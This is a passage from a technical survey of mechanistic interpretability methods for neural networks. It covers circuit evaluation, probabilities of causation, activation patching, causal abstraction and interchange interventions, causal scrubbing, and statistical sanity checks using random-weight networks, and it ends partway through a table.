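Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. Working backwards from the output by path patching, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. They ablated the other heads by replacing each one's activation with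 its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name to choose but kept the information about grammar.

They judged the circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Each criterion catches a different fault.

**Faithfulness** is the share of the full network's behaviour that the circuit reproduces. The formula in Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, can be applied to subject-verb agreement, with the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs as the score. Suppose the full model scores −0.30 on "The books on the table" and 0.60 on "The book on the table". To test a circuit, the analyst runs the model on the second prompt but holds every connection outside the circuit at its activation from the first. Suppose that the score now rises only to 0.51. Then

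faithfulness = (0.51 − (−0.30)) / (0.60 − (−0.30)) = 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90

The best faithfulness score is 1, and higher scores are not better. A circuit can score above 1 if it omits components that work against the correct answer, and Wang's team found heads that lower the score of the correct name. The ratio also becomes erratic when the full model's change is small. If the full model changes by 0.02 and the circuit by 0.06, faithfulness is 3, although the two changes differ by only 0.04. Wu and his co-authors argue that many of the extremely poor scores on individual prompts come from this feature of the formula and not from a bad circuit.

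**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything the network uses for the task. A circuit can be perfectly faithful without being complete. For example, the OR version of the coin network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Suppose the corrupted input is 0 and the clean input is 1. A circuit that contains only A, with B held at 0, gives the right output on both inputs, so its faithfulness is 1. But setting A to 0 on the clean input makes the circuit output 0, while the full network still outputs 1 because B is 1.

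Wang and his colleagues therefore required the circuit and the network to behave alike no matter which of the circuit's components were removed from both. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets to remove, so researchers can try only some of them. A test that needs less computation is to remove the whole circuit and see whether the rest of the network can still do the task.

**Minimality** requires that the circuit contain nothing irrelevant. Without this requirement, the full network would be the ideal circuit, since it is perfectly faithful and complete. Removing components one at a time would be too crude a test. In the example above, it would reject both A and B, because the output is preserved when only one of them is removed. A better test keeps a component if it makes a difference once some other part of the circuit has been removed.

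Wang's circuit improved on a simpler faithful circuit but failed the hardest of the team's own tests. One complication was a group of "backup" name movers, which took over only when the team ablated the regular ones.

Small circuits are easier to find when the components are features from a sparse autoencoder. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. About 100 features in the first model and 500 in the second accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took around 1,500 and 50,000 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because the feature circuits also included error terms, large vectors holding whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The team also left out the first third of each circuit when testing it, since early components respond to specific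 words that differed between the training and test sentences. Removing a few features from the network destroyed its performance, which is good evidence of completeness.

Making the circuits small enough to read still reduced their faithfulness. To study agreement across a relative clause by hand, the team shrank them to 86 components in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. At those sizes, each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

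### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

In the OR network, unit A is sufficient but not necessary to turn the output on. Asking only whether a component matters does not distinguish sufficiency from necessity. Pearl defined three probabilities that do, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much can be learned about each from data.

Write Y(A←0) for the value that Y would have had in a given run if someone had set A to 0. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the output would have been 0 without A, in runs where both were in fact 1:

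PN = P(Y(A←0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that A would have turned the output on, in runs where both were in fact 0:

PS = P(Y(A←1) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0)

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the output would follow A both ways:

PNS = P(Y(A←1) = 1 and Y(A←0) = 0)

In the OR network, the runs with A = 1 and Y = 1 are those where the coin came up 1. B is then also 1 and keeps the output on when A goes to 0, so PN is 0. When the coin comes up 0, both units are 0 and setting A to 1 turns the output on, so PS is 1. The output follows A both ways only when the coin is 0, which is half the time, so PNS is 0.5. A general relation confirms the result:

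PNS = P(A = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(A = 0, Y = 0) × PS = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

If the output is instead A AND B, the results for PN and PS are swapped. Setting A to 0 always turns the output off, but setting A to 1 does not turn it on when B is 0.

| Unit and network | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where Y = A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, where Y = A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, where Y = A OR B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, where Y = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

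PNS has the same value for OR and AND, so on its own it does not distinguish a redundant component from an indispensable one. It is also low for causes that are decisive only in rare cases. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example about loan refusals in which an applicant's gender has a PNS of 0.045 and her credit 0.18, and presents this ranking as a defect of the measure.

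In medicine, researchers can usually only put bounds on these probabilities. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 60%, Tian and Pearl's bounds put PNS between 0.3 and 0.6. It is exactly 0.3 if the drug never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it. With a neural network, the analyst can run each input with and without the intervention and calculate the probabilities by counting outcomes, unless the output is sampled text.

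Activations can take many values. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the bounds on probabilities of causation to variables with more than two values, but researchers still have to decide which activations count as the cause being "present".

Necessity and sufficiency can also be measured without interventions. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) define sufficiency as the share of cases with a factor that have the outcome, and necessity as the share of cases with the outcome that have the factor. They compare these to a classifier's precision and recall. Their framework concerns a model's inputs and also allows for interventions, and they reject the claim that non-causal versions are a mistake. For internal components, though, the non-causal version has the same weakness as probes. Applied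 to records of the original coin network, it gives unit B a perfect score on both measures.

### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two ways of patching. In noising, the analyst puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and sees whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, the analyst puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and sees whether the behaviour returns. If the coin is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, noising A tests necessity, as in PN, and denoising A tests sufficiency, as in PS.

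Noising and denoising therefore each miss some relevant units. Noising one unit at a time finds both inputs of an AND but neither input of an OR, while denoising does the reverse.

Successful denoising is also easy to overinterpret. In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising only the neuron's output restores the answer. But the neuron's saved activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so the result does not show that the network could predict "Prize" without the head.

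Papers do not always make the direction of patching clear. Méloux and colleagues say that ACDC and edge attribution patching, two widely used tools for finding circuits, restore clean activations. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes the same tools as noising methods. The disagreement matters because the direction determines which components a tool can find.

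Even two-way patching needs a control. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured 1,600 attention heads in a model that reads patients' notes. It tested necessity by ablating heads, and sufficiency by copying their activations into the model's run on another patient's note. At points in the text where the model had nothing to decide, 309 heads still had a statistically significant positive effect and 282 a negative one, after correction for the number of tests. Testing only for a significant effect would therefore select more than a third of the heads. To find the heads that matter for a particular decision, the analyst has to subtract the effect each head has even where there is no decision.

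*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks heads by necessity and sufficiency combined. As a control, it keeps only those whose ablation hurts the task of interest more than it hurts three matched comparison tasks. To find backup heads, it keeps each chosen head suppressed while testing the rest, since a backup that had no effect at first can have one later.

### Telling AND, OR and additive gates apart

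Chen's team used the disagreement between noising and denoising as a source of information. They considered a component that receives input from several others and distinguished three cases. In an AND gate, losing any input disables the receiver. In an OR gate, the receiver works as long as one input remains. In an additive gate, which they call an ADDER, each input contributes its own share.

Noising detects the inputs to AND and additive gates, and denoising detects the inputs to OR and additive gates. The team therefore built one circuit with each method. They labelled connections found only in the noising circuit as AND, those found only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those found in both as additive.

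They checked the labels in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They removed one or two inputs to the same component and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions. For AND gates, removing two inputs had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For additive gates, removing two had a considerably larger effect than removing one. Some of this follows from the labelling, since connections with a large effect when removed alone would not have been labelled OR. The comparison between one and two removals is better evidence, because the labels do not guarantee its result.

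The gates also help to explain why circuits that score well on faithfulness are often incomplete. The smallest faithful circuit needs every input to the AND and additive gates, but only one input to each OR gate. A method that rewards faithfulness and small size will drop the other OR inputs, and which ones it drops may depend on the order of the search or on a random starting point. Chen's team combined noising and denoising in three existing methods and compared circuits with equal numbers of connections. Removing the circuits found this way hurt the model's performance more than removing circuits found by noising alone, while faithfulness was about the same. Repeated runs also agreed more. With Edge Pruning, one of the three methods, and circuits of 5,000 connections, pairs of runs differed in about 510 fewer connections on average.

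The team matched the gates to the functions that Wang and his colleagues had described. OR gates almost always joined inputs with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates usually joined inputs with different functions.

However, the gate labels depend on the procedure. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it will contain additive connections that the other lacks, and the procedure will mislabel these as AND gates. The team handled this by making the two circuits the same size, which is an assumption about the network. The proportions of the three gates also varied with the search method, so they are weak evidence of how common each gate is.

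Other kinds of gate do not fit the scheme. In an exclusive-or of A and B, changing either input alone changes the output in both directions of patching. The gate would therefore count as additive under the scheme, even though changing both inputs together leaves the output unchanged.

### Adding interventions to information theory

In the original coin network, units A and B each had one bit of mutual information with the output. Several other measures also use bits, but are based on intervention instead of passive observation.

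Information flow, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed in 2008, is the closest to ordinary mutual information. The analyst sets A to each of its values as often as A normally takes that value, and measures how much information the setting gives about the output. In the original network, this is one bit for A and zero for B. In the OR network, setting A to 1 makes the output 1, and when A is set to 0, the coin determines the output. The output is therefore 1 in three-quarters of cases, and its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Knowing the setting reduces that to an average of 0.5 bits, so the flow is 0.31 bits.

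In 2013, Dominik Janzing and colleagues defined the causal strength of an arrow between two variables. To measure the strength of the arrow from A to the output, the analyst cuts it and feeds the output's equation a random value drawn from A's distribution, independent of everything else. The strength is the KL divergence between the original joint distribution of all the variables and the new one. In the OR network, the random value makes no difference when the coin is 1 and gives the wrong output half the time when the coin is 0, so the strength is 0.5 bits.

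| Unit and network, in bits | Mutual information with Y | Information flow to Y | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where Y = A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, where Y = A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, where Y = A OR B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| A, where Y = A AND B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| A, where Y = A XOR B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, causal strength is positive even though mutual information and information flow are both zero. Mutual information is zero because A and B are copies of one coin, so their exclusive-or is always 0. Information flow is zero because the output is 1 half the time whether the analyst sets A to 0 or to 1. But in any single run, flipping A flips the output. Causal strength reflects this because its calculation includes the coin and B as well as the output. Ay and Polani also defined a version of information flow in which the analyst sets B too, and that version gives one bit.

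Neither measure distinguishes OR from AND, because both average over the coin's two values. This averaging removes the distinction between necessity and sufficiency that PN and PS preserve.

To compute effective information, which Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced in 2003, the analyst sets the variable to each of its values equally often, however rare they are in practice. Suppose that Y = A, and that A is 1 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Mutual information and information flow are then both about 0.08 bits, because A hardly ever varies, but effective information is a full bit. It measures what the wiring can transmit, whatever the inputs. This could be useful for a mechanism that is seldom active but important, such as a response to a rare type of request. But equal weighting may include many states that no prompt would produce. For a continuous activation, the result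 also depends on the chosen range and, as with mutual information, on the bin width.

Scythia Marrow, Eric Michaud and Erik Hoel applied effective information to neural networks in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (2020). They fed evenly distributed random values into the layers of small classifiers and tracked how much information reached the next layer during training. They could separate how well individual connections transmitted a disturbance from how much the connections interfered with one another. These measures describe whole layers, so they do not identify which components produce a particular behaviour. Activation patching is much easier to apply to a language model, because the difference between two logits can be calculated directly from the model's output, whereas the information measures require estimating a probability distribution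 over activations with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

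## The case for testing an explanation as a causal model

A ranking of important components doesn't show what each component contributes. Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. It could compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. In both cases activation patching would find a component that holds an intermediate sum and has a large effect on the output, but we couldn't tell from the size of the effect which sum it was. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues think an explanation should answer such questions. On their view, an explanation is a causal model with far fewer variables than the network, and it is right only if it predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the network. They call this relation between a network and a simpler model causal abstraction.

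### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with the adding network. The hypothesis is a two-step algorithm, S = a + b followed by output = S + c. The analyst picks a location L in the network that might hold S and carries out an interchange intervention:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
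2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). S is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the base input again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by running it on (1, 2, 3) with the activation that L had on (4, 5, 6).
5. Check whether the network also answers 12.

Step 4 is ordinary activation patching, but here the algorithm specifies the correct answer in advance. An answer of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use L, and an answer of 15 would suggest that L carries the whole sum.

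One swap is not enough, though. With these two inputs, a network that stored b + c at L would also output 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Using (7, 1, 5) as a second source input distinguishes the two possibilities.

| What L carries | Answer after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after a swap from (7, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 7 |
| a alone | 9 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

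Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. For n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[N(b, L←s) = A(b, S←s)]

where N(b, L←s) is the network's answer on base b with L's activation taken from source s, A(b, S←s) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and 1[...] is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and so a million swaps. For language models, analysts have to make do with a sample.

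A useless alignment can still score above zero. If L had no effect on the adding network's output, 6.7% of swaps would still give the right answer, because a + b is sometimes the same in both inputs. When the answer is yes or no, chance agreement can be 50% or higher.

The algorithm to test is "S copies the coin, and the output copies S". In the original coin network, matching S to unit A gives an IIA of 1, while matching it to unit B gives ½, which is chance. In the OR network, matching S to A alone gives ¾, because the swap fails only when the base coin is 1 and the source coin is 0. Matching S to A and B together gives 1.

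### What the alignment map has to satisfy

An alignment map assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of activations, along with a function that translates those activations into a value of the variable. It can leave some activations out altogether. Write τ for the translation of the network's state into the algorithm's variables, i for an intervention on the network, and ω(i) for the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if

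τ(N with i, run on x) = (A with ω(i), run on τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention that the map covers. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

This is a demanding condition, and an algorithm can fail it even if it gives the right output on every input. In the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

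½ (|x₁ − x₂| + x₁ + x₂)

One explanation of a network that outputs the larger of two numbers reduces it to an algorithm with a single yes-or-no variable, "is x₁ at least as large as x₂?", which outputs x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ otherwise. This is presented as an exact abstraction, but it fails an interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is (3, 1) and the source input is (9, 2). The answer is yes for both, so the algorithm still outputs 3 after the swap. In the network, the swap combines the source's difference, 7, with the base's sum, 4, and the output becomes ½ (7 + 4) = 5.5. An algorithm whose variable held the size of the difference would pass.

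The condition allows every neuron at L to receive input from c, and the activation at L to correlate with c, as long as none of the information about c at L affects the output.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues first tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of phrases such as "every" and "not every". A network based on BERT reached 88% accuracy, and its internal structure partly matched the logical algorithm behind the dataset's labels. An LSTM, an older type of network, showed no such match, but its accuracy was only 46%, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether two successful networks can work differently.

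### Finding the right directions

Early tests of this kind assumed that each variable had its own neurons. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to carry other variables. Suppose the adding network has two neurons at some layer:

h₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c

h₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c

output = 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂ = S + c

On the base input (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold (0.6, 4.2), and on the source input (4, 5, 6) they hold (3.6, 10.2). Swapping h₁ gives an output of 6.6, swapping h₂ gives 14.4, and swapping both gives 15. None of these is 12, so it looks as if the network doesn't use the algorithm.

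Rotating the axes changes the result. The combination 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ equals S, and −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals c, so in the new coordinates the base is (3, 3) and the source is (9, 6). Replacing only the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, 3). In the original neuron coordinates this is (5.4, 7.8), and the output is 12.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learn it from the swaps themselves, a method they call distributed alignment search:

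1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that S may occupy.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activation space.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activations.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotate the result back, and let the base run finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust the rotation slightly so that this answer becomes more probable. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
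6. Repeat over many pairs of inputs, then compute the IIA.

They tested the search on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike (both match or both mismatch). The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With a learned rotation, it reached an IIA of up to 100%, compared with at most 60% from a brute-force search over groups of neurons. A rival algorithm that only remembers the first object also solves the task, but its IIA stayed near chance, at about 50%. These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance because they come from the training pairs and the best of three runs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which looks for number variables in small networks, instead scores the search on swaps held out from training.

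A successful swap also doesn't show whether the subspace holds a result or only the values used to compute it. The adding network might store a and b separately at L and add them later, and the swap would still give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. To check for this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found. In a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the subspace for "does the first word entail the second?" (as "dog" entails "mammal") contained a smaller subspace that carried a word's identity, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT was apparently storing the two words rather than the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the same test reached an IIA of only about 51%, so that network seems to have computed the relation.

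Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights. It could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but the IIA rose as the hidden layer grew far beyond the 16 dimensions of the input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. They regard this as evidence that the search cannot create behaviour from nothing. The rise is also a reason to run the same random-weight check on any large network before trusting a high score.

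### A 7-billion-parameter model, and work since

The original search needed a separate run for each possible value of k, so trying every value for a layer with 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 runs. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) changed the search to learn k along with the rotation. They applied this version to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small now but was far larger than the models the method had been used on before. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say yes if the amount fell inside the range.

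The four algorithms compared all solve the task perfectly. One checks whether the amount is above the lower bound and stores the result as a variable, and another does this for both bounds. For these two, IIA reached 85%, which is Alpaca's accuracy on the task, compared with about 50% for a random rotation. The third computes the midpoint of the range, and the fourth stores the range as a single unit. Their IIA peaked at around 72%, compared with a random baseline of about 60%.

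The result favours boundary checks over midpoints, which Alpaca's answers alone could not have distinguished. It doesn't show which of the two leading algorithms is better, but there is no need to choose between them because the one-bound version is a coarser description of the two-bound version. A fifth algorithm that wasn't tested might also have done well.

Later work has extended the method. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) replaces the rotation with any learnable invertible function and sets aside a subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* learns linear maps between two networks, so that a value such as the number of items counted so far can move from one network into the other. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to use the same swaps as a signal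 to train a network until its internals follow a chosen algorithm.

All of these methods except the transfer between networks need someone to propose an algorithm, which is hard for complex tasks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying it. They make variants of each network by altering components that its circuit doesn't need. They count the two networks as equivalent if a network's activations are at least as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants.

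The score, which runs from 0 to 1, was tested on six hand-written algorithms that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count. The score averaged 0.43 between pairs of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one. On the task with Mary and John, it was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. The interventions only create the variants. The comparison is a correlational measure of similarity, so it has the weakness that similar activations need not play the same causal role.

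### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing also tests a whole explanation, but it uses swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. *Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, starts from the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies which activations can be replaced in this way.

When the adding network receives (1, 2, 3), it answers 6. If L carries only a + b, replacing its activation with one from any other input where a + b = 3 should not change the answer, so the analyst draws such an input at random, say (0, 3, 8). The path that should carry c gets its activation from an input that ends in 3, such as (7, 7, 3). Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant come from inputs chosen without restriction. The procedure works backwards from the output and treats every connection this way. If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers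 6. If L carried b + c instead, the swap would bring in 3 + 8 = 11 and the answer would be wrong.

The score is the share of the network's original performance that remains after scrambling. Causal scrubbing is therefore a strong test for omitted variables, because it scrambles anything important that the hypothesis leaves out, which lowers the score. Redwood Research used it to refine accounts of how a small language model continues repeated text and how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

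Causal scrubbing is weaker at testing what the included parts do. Geiger and colleagues point out that it uses the algorithm only to choose suitable inputs and never intervenes on it. In the original coin network, a hypothesis that both A and B pass the coin on to the output would survive, since scrubbing would replace each unit's value with an identical one. An interchange intervention on B alone would show that this hypothesis is wrong. A hypothesis so detailed that no two inputs count as equivalent would also survive, because it would permit no real replacements.

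### Averages, worst cases and divergences

The core theory contains no probabilities, since it deals with deterministic networks. They enter once the match is imperfect, as it nearly always is in practice. The journal version defines the degree of match by three choices:

- a score for how close the network's result is to the algorithm's
- a probability distribution over interventions
- a statistic that reduces the scores to one number

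IIA is the special case in which the score is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and the statistic is the average.

An average can hide rare failures. Suppose the adding network handles every swap correctly except those where the source has a = b = 9, for which its answer is too low by 10. That happens in 1% of swaps, so the IIA is 0.99 and the average error is 0.1, but the worst error is 10. Sander Beckers and colleagues proposed using the maximum error instead of the average. This suits a safety argument in which a single failure matters. However, nobody can run every swap on a language model, and the largest error in a sample may fall well short of the true maximum.

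The distribution over interventions matters just as much. If the analyst uses only pairs of inputs with different values of a + b, the score of a network that ignores L falls from 6.7% to zero.

Agreement also doesn't measure the network's confidence. After a swap, the network might give "12" a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, and either would count as a match. The KL divergence from the algorithm's output, which gives "12" a probability of 1, is −log₂ of the network's probability. That is 0.74 bits in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Distributed alignment search trains on a closely related quantity because a yes-or-no score has no useful gradient.

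The causal models can be random, for instance when a language model samples its text. According to *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024), the theory of approximate abstraction covers this case by taking the expected distance between the two models over their hidden random inputs.

### A common language for other methods

The journal version also claims to unify most of mechanistic interpretability, from patching and circuits to sparse autoencoders. It tries to do this by finding the simple causal model that each method implicitly tests.

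For mediation analysis, the simple model is a chain from input to mediator to output. A component carries the whole effect of the input exactly when the chain needs no extra arrow from input to output. For ablation and circuits, the simple model has an input, an output and a switch that turns the ablation on or off. The hypothesis then specifies only what the network does with the switch on and with it off. Geiger and colleagues note that such a study can determine whether a network uses a concept but not how.

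Steering adds a fixed vector to a network's activations to push its output in some direction. It can work even on a part of the network whose activation is the same for every input. An interchange intervention there would have no effect, because it would replace the activation with an identical one. Successful steering therefore shows how to control the network without showing how the network computes its output.

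The unification is most useful for comparing how much researchers claim when they use each method. Methods that fit the same framework can still differ in how informative they are, since the switch in an ablation study is a far cruder explanation than an algorithm with named variables. Zhang is less enthusiastic about the unification, and judges that the theory so far mainly formalises existing methods.

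### What it takes to run an algorithm

The philosophical defence treats causal abstraction as an account of computation itself. Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a given algorithm. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost everything computes almost anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer that the mapping must respect interventions. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the system's state can be redescribed without losing information, for example by a rotation, so that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the redescribed system.

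They also set three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Unit B in the coin network meets only the first.

The difficulty is deciding how much redescription to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. One unit computes the final answer directly from all four objects, while another records whether the first pair matches but has no effect on the answer. Under a suitably contrived redescription, this circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair in turn. They also accept a recent proof that, if redescription is unlimited, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

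They keep the permissive definition anyway, arguing that it still guarantees control over the system in principle. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do on new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes by checking each pair in turn, the child should be able to compare pairs of arrows too, but a contrived mapping gives no reason to expect this.

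That reply makes prediction on new inputs part of the test, and there is some early evidence that simple mappings pass it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as the price problem with amounts in Turkish lira.

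## The case for treating explanations as statistical estimates

An interchange intervention accuracy of 85%, like the one for Alpaca, comes from a sample of swaps, usually after a search through many possible alignments. Another sample would give a somewhat different figure, and a long enough search may find an alignment that seems to work even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) extends this concern to every kind of explanation. It argues that researchers infer an explanation from limited data, much as they infer a drug's effect from a trial, so they should give it error bars, compare it with a null model (a system known to lack the mechanism in question), and state which quantity they are estimating.

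### A dead fish in a brain scanner

The title refers to a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Under the standard analysis of the time, the signal in parts of the salmon's brain correlated with the task.

The mistake was not correcting for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If noise gives each of 10,000 volumes a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking active, about ten will look active. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5% over 10,000 tests, each test needs a p-value below 0.000005.

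*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews as input. Several directions in the network's activations correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

These two results have different causes. The correlations are weak, and a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The probe's success is probably real, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "terrible". More data would only confirm that success, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the network computes sentiment.

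### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Researchers often judge an autoencoder's features by whether a language model can describe them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active, writes a description, and must then use it to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones.

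The team scored features this way in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no activation could correspond to a particular word.

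The features differed in ways the score didn't capture. In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks mostly responded to one or a few. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score whether or not training produced it. Heap and his co-authors don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider in their small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such scores distinguished trained networks from random ones well.

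Random networks can have describable features because text itself is sparse, in the sense that only a few of the many possible topics and words occur in any passage. Write the input vector as x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros and D holds one direction for each entry. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries of z are active, but they correspond to new directions, and an autoencoder can find them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that these may make activations even sparser.

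In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed those parts at random values and trained the rest, working mainly with Gemma-2-2B. These partly random baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on how well language models could describe the features (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features predicted concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and targeted edits such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing its language (0.73 against 0.72).

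The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the baseline that did best on descriptions and edits was only partly random. Each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction that meets this condition can still have a similarity of 0.6 with one learned from the data, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. That is still high for random directions, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

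Their synthetic experiment is better evidence because they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. They built the data from 3,200 features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Questions, allowed explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes a general form for interpretability problems. An explanation is a simplified model that answers causal questions about the network, such as "what would the output be if this activation were zero?" The analyst chooses three things:

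- μ, a probability distribution over the questions
- E, the class of allowed explanations
- D, a measure of the error in an answer

Write q(N) for the true answer to question q about network N with its input distribution, and e(q) for the answer that explanation e gives. The score of e is its expected error:

L(e) = average of D(q(N), e(q)) over questions q drawn from μ

The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest expected error. Three familiar measures turn out to be special cases.

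| Measure | Questions (μ) | Allowed explanations (E) | Error (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with this recorded activation? | Linear classifiers | 1 if wrong, 0 if right |
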